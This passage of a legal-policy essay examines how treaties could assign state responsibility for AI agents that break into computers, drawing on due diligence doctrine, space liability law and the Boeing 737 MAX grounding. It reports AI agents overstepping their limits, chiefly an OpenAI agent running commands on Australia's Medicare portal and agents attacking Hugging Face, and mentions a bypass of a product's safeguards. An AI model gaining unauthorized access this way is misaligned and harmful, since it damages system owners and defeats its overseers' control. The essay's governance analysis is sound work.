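Lawyers call the standard due diligence. It requires reasonable effort, so a state that makes that effort but fails to prevent the harm is not in breach. The ICJ developed the idea in its 2010 judgment on a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorized on its river border with Argentina. The court said states must use the means at their disposal to prevent significant environmental damage to their neighbors, which includes assessing risky projects beforehand and supervising private operators. Argentina proved that Uruguay had failed to inform it properly about the project,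 but not that the mill had caused unlawful pollution.

The Srebrenica case shows how far this duty can differ from attribution. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide but was not liable for committing it. That duty came from a specific treaty, the Genocide Convention. The ICJ awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that an effort by Serbia would have averted the killings. A government that proves another state's lack of diligence may therefore win a declaration of breach but no compensation.

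Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty for cyber operations. In 2015, a UN expert group recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber operations. In statements collected by the UN in 2021, the United States said it had not found the state practice that would support such a general legal duty. Australia was more favorable, saying that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful operation from its territory if it knows of the operation and is able to end it.

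There is also a practical reason for doubt. Albania could see its coast, but a government sees very little of what happens inside a private data center, and most people would object if it tried to see more. If its duty covers only what it actually knows, a government has to do little until somebody complains, but if the duty extends to what it *should* have known, the government might have to carry out a lot of surveillance.

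*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a wider duty under international law to regulate AI because it may threaten human existence, even without scientific consensus about the danger. If AI violates the right to life, the state must provide an effective remedy, and after a harmful attack it would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. The paper rejects the excuse that designers could not predict what their system would do, and argues that they should bear more responsibility if they went ahead despite a grave risk.

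This argument is reasonable for red lines on weapons of mass destruction, but it is harder to apply to a guessed password, which threatens nobody's life. Even under the Commission's articles, a duty to prevent an event is fairly weak before anything has gone wrong, because a state breaches it only when the event occurs. A red-line treaty could avoid this by adding a separate duty to test models or supervise developers, which a state could breach without any break-in.

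### The rules for space objects

Most of these arguments are unnecessary in space law, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, as the *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space* recalls. This includes private activities, which a state must authorize and continually supervise. If a private satellite operator breaks the treaty's rules, its state is responsible, and nobody has to prove that the government controlled the operator.

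The treaty also makes states liable for damage. According to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, this liability is very broad, and the treaty does not explicitly require fault or even a wrongful act. The paper adds that the treaty leaves unclear how this liability relates to the general responsibility for national activities. States clarified the rules in the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972).

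The convention defines a **launching State** as a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for it. Suppose the Brazilian government pays an American company to launch a satellite from New Zealand. All three countries would normally be launching States. If debris from the launch destroys a house in Chile, each is absolutely liable, so Chile does not have to prove fault. When states launch together, the victim can demand the full amount from any one of them. The state that pays can then claim contributions from the others, and the launching States can agree on their shares in advance. If the damage is to another state's object in space, the victim must prove fault.

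The convention has hardly been tested. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

AI activities have rough counterparts to each of these links, but none fits very well:

| Link in space law | Nearest link in AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
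| The state that launches | The state whose company starts the agent | A launch happens once, from one place. Anyone who has the weights can start them anywhere, any number of times |
| The state that procures the launch | The state of the customer who orders the task | The convention mentions a *state* that procures a launch, while most AI customers are private |
| The state whose territory or facility is used | The state where the data center stands | Software can split a task among several countries or move it halfway through |
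| The state where somebody built a part | The state where a company trained or fine-tuned the weights | Parts count as part of the space object, but building one does not make a state a launching State |

The last row is the most difficult case for a red line. A model may have acquired its tendency to break in during training, but a literal copy of the space rule would leave out the country where it was trained. Drafters could treat publishing weights as a launch, but the developer's state would then be absolutely liable for anything anyone did with the copies, for as long as any copy existed. Few governments would accept that liability without banning open weights.

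The rule for territory, by contrast, covers too much. Absolute liability makes most sense when the state could have refused to allow the activity. A government can license every rocket launched from its soil because launches are few and easy to detect, but it can't review the millions of jobs that a large data center runs in a day.

### One break-in, five states

Suppose a developer in state A trains a model and publishes the weights. A company in B fine-tunes them for office work and publishes the result. A bookkeeping firm in D rents computers in C to run an agent on the fine-tuned model. On Monday the agent gets into a supplier's server in E and starts corrupting its records. E's government traces the connection and warns C's government on Tuesday. C does nothing until Friday, when the host stops the agent. The supplier has lost $900,000, $700,000 of it after C could reasonably have acted.

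Every company is private, and no government knew of the plan. All five states have ratified a red-line treaty that forbids them from using AI to break into computers.

To establish **attribution**, E would have to prove that one of the companies was a state organ, exercised governmental authority, or acted on a state's instructions or under its effective control, or that a government adopted the break-in afterwards. None of this happened, so none of the four states broke the prohibition, and E recovers nothing.

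The result would change if the firm in D were a tax office. Article 4 would then apply, and E would only need to link the agent to that office and show the unauthorized entry. A, B and C would still owe nothing on this basis, because none of them had knowingly helped D. Whether any state is in breach therefore depends on who ran the agent, even if the break-in, the weights and the prompt are the same.

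**Due diligence** gives E a decent claim against C, if the duty applies to computers at all. E must prove what C knew, what C could have done, and that C's failure to act made the damage worse. Tuesday's warning establishes C's knowledge, and the host's stopping the agent on Friday suggests that the host could have stopped it earlier. E could seek up to $700,000, since the other $200,000 was lost too early to claim.

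To make a case against A and B, E would need to show that their governments should have required the companies to test the models before publishing them, and that a test would have prevented this break-in. The adjudicator would have to settle whether the behavior came from the original training, the fine-tuning or the firm's prompt, which raises all the difficulties of proving a case against the weights. D might be in breach if it had ignored earlier complaints about the firm, but E did not warn D on Tuesday, though it probably should have.

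Under a **launching-State rule**, E would have to prove that it suffered the damage, that this agent caused it, and that the state it pursues was a launching State. It wouldn't need to prove what anyone knew. C qualifies because it supplied the territory, and D qualifies if the rule treats a private firm's launch as a launch by the firm's state. E can demand all $900,000 from C, which can then try to recover part of it from D. The convention doesn't fix each state's share of the compensation for a joint launch. For certain accidents in space, it divides the cost according to fault, or equally if the degree of fault can't be established. An equal split here would cost C and D $450,000 each. A and B pay nothing unless publication counts as a launch.

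This is by far the best outcome for E, but it is harsh on C to make it liable for the first $200,000, since it knew nothing at that stage. A fairer treaty might make the operator's state absolutely liable and the host's state liable only for what happens after a warning. D would then pay for everything, with C jointly liable for the $700,000. Developers' states could have a separate duty to require tests before publication.

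Even a generous rule does little when the operator is unidentified. Satellite debris lands somewhere and may carry markings, but E has only a network address, which may belong to a computer the agent hijacked in a sixth country. The convention gives the victim a year to claim after it identifies the launching State, but has no procedure for making another country hand over a host's logs. The operator could also choose a host in a country outside the treaty.

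### The Medicare portal

A break-in to a government's computers has already crossed a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, which the agency Services Australia runs.

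OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface without a password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access.

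The disclosure was slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days, until 10 September, before emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

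Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about being notified late. He also ordered the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Australia has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

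These reported steps were aimed at the company and at Australia's own agencies. Australia does not appear to have publicly demanded anything from the United States, such as compensation or an investigation. It may have held back for diplomatic reasons, but its legal case would also have been weak.

The entry would violate the hypothetical red line, regardless of OpenAI's intent. Australia would need evidence that the US government had directed the agent, or that OpenAI was exercising governmental authority, to attribute the entry to the United States. No such evidence is public. Being important to a country's economy or signing a voluntary accord with its president does not make a company a state organ.

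A due diligence claim would conflict with the US position that no such general duty exists. Even if it did, nothing suggests that the US government knew about the intrusion while it was happening. Australia could argue that the US government should have required developers to contain their agents. But the intrusion came more than three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nine days before OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity that preceded that attack. The risk would be much harder to dismiss if a similar intrusion happened now.

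The delay is closer to the Corfu Channel case, where Albania failed to give warning. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before it told Australia. If US officials had also known and said nothing, Australia would have an argument, although the access had already ended. A treaty could address this more directly by requiring states to make their companies notify foreign victims within, say, 72 hours of discovering a break-in.

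If a launching-State rule covered private operators, the United States would be answerable, because OpenAI is an American company and ran the agent itself. The location of the servers could only make another state answerable as well. OpenAI has admitted the intrusion, so Australia would have little to prove about who did it. Under the convention's timetable, Australia would have until September 2027 to present a claim. If a year of negotiations brought no settlement, either side could ask for a three-member commission, whose decision would be binding only if both had agreed to that.

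But Australia might win this argument and still recover almost nothing. The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Reading program files is none of these, and a small test file hardly counts as damage. Australia could claim what it spent on investigating and repairing the portal, but the United States would reply that the flaw already existed. The United States could also try to reduce its liability by showing that Australia was grossly negligent, though a security flaw alone probably would not meet that standard.

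The space rules require states to compensate victims of accidents, while a red line forbids conduct that may cause no measurable damage. A treaty that borrowed the launching-State idea would therefore have to make a state responsible for the unauthorized entry itself, even if it caused no damage. That state could then owe an explanation, access to the logs and proof that its company had fixed the problem, plus compensation if the victim had lost anything.

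## Can one agreement use several units at once?

A red-line treaty can use several units at once, as civil aviation regulation does. Regulators certify the design of an aircraft, each aircraft built to that design, and the airline that flies it. Several states share the supervision. The system rests on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN's aviation agency.

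### Three certificates and three states

A **type certificate** covers a design. The manufacturer has to show through analysis, laboratory tests and test flights that the design meets the safety rules, and the regulator checks its work. For a change to an existing design, the regulator issues an amended certificate. In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Elwell (2019), then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that the 737 received its original certificate in 1967 and the MAX received an amended one in 2017, after five years and 297 certification flights.

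A certificate of airworthiness covers one aircraft. An airline that buys two planes of the same model needs two certificates, according to Yicai Global's *China stops issuing airworthiness certificates for Boeing 737 Max planes*. An air operator certificate covers the airline, including its training and maintenance, and the regulator can revoke it.

ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) divides the duties of states by role. The roles include the three in the table and one for the state where the manufacturer builds the aircraft.

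| Unit | State | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Design | State of design | Certify the design and give every state that operates the aircraft the information it needs for safety |
| Single aircraft | State of registry | Decide whether the aircraft is still fit to fly |
| Airline | State of the operator | Supervise how the airline flies and maintains its aircraft |

Leasing complicates this division. If a Brazilian airline leases a plane from an Irish company and the plane stays on Ireland's register, Irish inspectors are responsible for an aircraft they may rarely see. Under Article 83 bis of the convention, Ireland and Brazil can agree to transfer some of Ireland's duties to Brazil, including those for the certificate of airworthiness and the crew's licenses. Other states that have joined the amendment must recognize the transfer. According to AviationPros' *Article 83 bis*, ICAO introduced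 the amendment in 1980, but not enough states had ratified it until 1997. An AI treaty would need a similar clause for companies that run agents abroad, and the 17-year wait is a good reason to include it from the start.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA did not ground the model, but nine days later it ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals so that crews would recognize a fault in MCAS, software that could move the aircraft's stabilizer without a command from the pilots.

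In December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life if nobody fixed the software, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. The committee's staff considered this far too optimistic, partly because a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, rather than the four seconds expected under FAA guidance. Airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software.

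On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. China's regulator grounded the model the next day. The accident had "some degree of similarity" to an earlier MAX 8 crash because both aircraft were newly delivered and crashed in the takeoff phase, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, followed on 12 March because it could not exclude similar causes, according to its *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019).

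Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" that evening, although more than 40 countries had acted. Those countries may not each have made an independent assessment. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing 737-8 “MAX” and Boeing 737-9 “MAX” Limitation of Operations* (2019), for example, cites external reports of similarities between the crashes.

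The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after investigators had found new evidence in the wreckage and refined the satellite data on the flight path. Even then, it said only that the similarities between the crashes justified looking into a possible shared cause. All these regulators acted on the possibility of a shared cause, but they disagreed about whether the circumstances of the crashes were enough or they also needed physical evidence.

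The FAA's own risk estimate gave it some reason to act sooner. If all 4,800 aircraft in the expected fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 accumulated at most about 140 aircraft-years in the 132 days between the crashes, so at that rate the chance of another such crash was roughly 1.5%. A second crash so soon suggested that the estimate was too low, but only if both crashes had the same cause, which investigators had not yet established.

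Both crashed aircraft were MAX 8s, but the FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), also covered the MAX 9 because the two models had "nearly identical design features". The order bound airlines and anyone else flying either model in the United States, although none of them had designed the software.

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, but this did not immediately return the aircraft to service (FAA, 2021). Airlines had to install the design changes and get their revised pilot training approved, and the FAA inspected each newly built MAX individually. Other countries made their own decisions. Under the *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, the FAA could restrict a foreign aircraft's access to US airspace if its state of registry required neither the fix nor an equally safe alternative.

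Regulators used a different unit for another defect in the same aircraft. In June 2019, Boeing reported that up to 148 wing parts from a supplier might be defective. According to the FAA, the parts could be on 179 MAX aircraft and 133 of the older 737 NG. Boeing identified the aircraft by serial number, and the FAA required their operators to find and remove the parts within ten days. Regulators had grounded the whole type for a suspected design flaw, but for a bad batch of parts they required action only on certain aircraft from two model lines. An AI adjudicator could also choose the unit according to the suspected cause, treating a reckless system prompt as a fault in one configuration and a fault from training as a fault in the weights.

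### A layered rule for AI

The following rule applies this approach to the ban on unauthorized entry. It is only an illustration, and no treaty contains it.

1. **Instance:** The logged conduct of running copies is the evidence. A reliable log of one unauthorized entry into a real computer is enough for a breach.
2. **Configuration:** The adjudicator presumes that every copy with the same weights, scaffold, prompts, tools and safeguards is unsafe, until the deployer shows otherwise.
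3. **Model family:** If tests with other prompts and tools show that the weights break in more often than the rule allows, the adjudicator extends the presumption to related variants, until the developer shows otherwise.
4. **Company:** The deployer must stop the copies, keep the records and notify the victim. The developer must test the variants. Each pays for its own failures.
5. **State:** The state where a company is based must make it comply and warn other states about the danger. If it fails to do so, it answers to them.

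Extending a finding from one copy to its configuration needs little evidence because the copies differ only in context and chance. The deployer could rebut the presumption that the finding applies to the configuration by showing that an attacker had taken over the one copy, or that the log belonged to another system. Extending the finding to the model family needs tests, because a different prompt or a little more training can change the behavior.

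| Layer | Remedy | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Stop the run, save its logs and cancel its passwords | Deployer or host |
| Configuration | Suspend every copy, then change the prompt, tools or filters | Deployer |
| Model family | Suspend the variants or cut their network access; withdraw the weights if no safeguard works | Developer |
| Company | Notify and compensate the victim; pay a fine if at fault | Developer or deployer |
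| State | Enforce the orders, hand over logs and compensate the victim's state if it failed to act | Government |

A suspension should let investigators keep working. While the MAX was grounded, the FAA allowed flights without passengers for repairs and testing. Investigators could similarly run suspended AI weights on an isolated network. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could not query the research model, which made its behavior harder to explain.

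### Three cases

The cases in the next table are modeled on AlienChat, the Hugging Face attack, and the pair of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AlienChat would need a red line on content instead of computer entry, but the layers would work the same way.

| | App that rewrites a model's instructions | Group of agents in a company's own test | One model sold with two sets of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
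| Evidence | Conversations, matched to the prompt in use at the time | Logs of the runs and of the agents' messages | Logs from the product that failed |
| Same configuration | Every conversation under that prompt | Every agent with the same weights and test setup | Every copy of that product, but not of the other |
| Model family | Only if the model also fails with a plain prompt | Related models, if tests show that the weights fail | Both products, if tests show that the shared weights fail |
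| Company that must act first | The app's operator | The company running the test | The developer |
| First remedy | Suspend the app and remove the prompt | Stop the test and cut the agents' connections | Suspend or repair the product that failed |

The second case would be more complicated than it looks in the table. The company would have to suspend agents that never attacked anybody, including some that had refused to. Suspending them seems acceptable in a test, since stopping the test would do little harm. Suspension would be harder to accept if the agents were doing paid work for thousands of customers, and the adjudicator might then let the deployer disconnect them from the internet instead.

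In the third case, the rule would have required the US government to justify its restrictions on Fable and Mythos separately in June 2026. A way around Fable's safeguards would have been a reason to suspend Fable. To restrict Mythos as well, officials would have needed evidence that the weights the two systems share exceeded the limit in a test the rule permitted.

### Another combination of levels

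Goemans and colleagues also want to regulate at several levels. They would combine better testing of models with rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud providers, and with measures that help society withstand the harm these don't prevent. Their levels are places where somebody could reduce a risk, while the layers above are steps in deciding a case. They don't say when a failure at one level should count at another, or which state should be responsible for it.

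Their proposal for testing would improve the third layer. Testers would ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do. Drafters could use this approach to decide which tools and prompts a test may include. For example, a test for published weights might assume a small team with a month and a few rented computers.

Their rule for systems fits a red line less well. They would expect a system's provider to test it for safety mainly when the system is much more capable than the model inside it. The bookkeeping firm's agent probably isn't, since the firm added only ordinary tools and a reckless instruction. The firm would therefore have no special duties until its agent broke in, whereas a red line on conduct applies to the firm from the start.

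Goemans and colleagues think company rules are a foundation but need other rules added to them, because company rules work poorly when responsibility is spread among many parties and can turn into box-ticking. They expect critics to call the combination a premature patchwork, and reply that governments will be unprepared if they wait for model-level rules to fail. That is a good argument for starting work on the other levels, but it doesn't settle what happens when two regulators give one company conflicting orders. Under the layered rule, the adjudicator would need the power to overrule both regulators.

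### Where the rule could fail

**Several companies may blame one another.** This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not have a single point of failure because the trained pilot was part of the system. The FAA's top safety official also defended the design by saying that it relied on pilots to intervene, but Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

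An AI developer could similarly argue that it relied on deployers to approve every login, while the deployer could reply that it relied on the developer's training of the agent. A treaty could let a company count another party's precaution as a safeguard only if that party had agreed to take it. Whoever can stop the agent fastest should have to do so before anyone decides who was at fault, just as airlines had to stop flying the MAX.

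**A company may face several consequences for one event.** A single break-in could lead to a suspended product, suspended variants, compensation and a fine. The FAA separated protection from punishment by applying the penalties in its order to later flights that violated it, not to the crashes. A small business could be fined up to $13,333 per flight, and an airline could lose its certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest could ask a court to review the order within 60 days.

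An AI treaty could similarly limit each company to one fine per break-in and reserve further fines for disobeying an order. Suspensions would still be expensive, even if they don't count as penalties. A developer that loses a product for three months because one customer wrote a reckless prompt could fairly complain, so the adjudicator should be required to rule on the family within weeks.

**Not every operator of an open-weight model can be identified.** The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) lists all 59 operators of the Boeing 737 MAX by name. Nobody has such a list for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so orders to the developer and the known deployers would leave out everyone the adjudicator couldn't find.

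Cloud companies could find some of the others through measures that Goemans and colleagues discuss, such as identity checks on customers, automated scans for misuse and alerts for unusual patterns of computing. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law and the cost of monitoring may rule out some of these measures, and that a hacking agent might not use enough computing power to stand out. None of the measures would detect someone who runs the weights on their own machines. Once the weights are public, the layered rule therefore mostly works against one deployer at a time.

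**Aviation has stable designs and decades of data.** Elwell could point to a single passenger death on US commercial airlines in ten years, over more than 90 million flights. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, and developers may change a model's weights almost every week. Aviation regulators also know fairly well what two similar aircraft have in common, but an AI regulator can't yet tell how well shared training predicts shared behavior. The presumption for a model family is therefore weaker than the one that justified grounding the MAX 9.

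But experience with the 737 did not prevent the crashes. Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft in a redesign in March 2016, and the FAA staff who assessed pilot training did not learn of it until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing and the FAA then each reviewed the certification and found no violation of the rules. Having followed a testing procedure should therefore not be a complete defense for a company that crosses a red line.

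AI adjudicators also have an advantage over aviation regulators, who had to reconstruct two flights from wreckage, flight recorders and satellite data. If the deployer has kept the configuration, investigators can run the same agent hundreds of times on an isolated network and see how often it guesses the password. For short tasks this might take a few days, so a presumption would rarely need to last as long as the 20 months the MAX was grounded.
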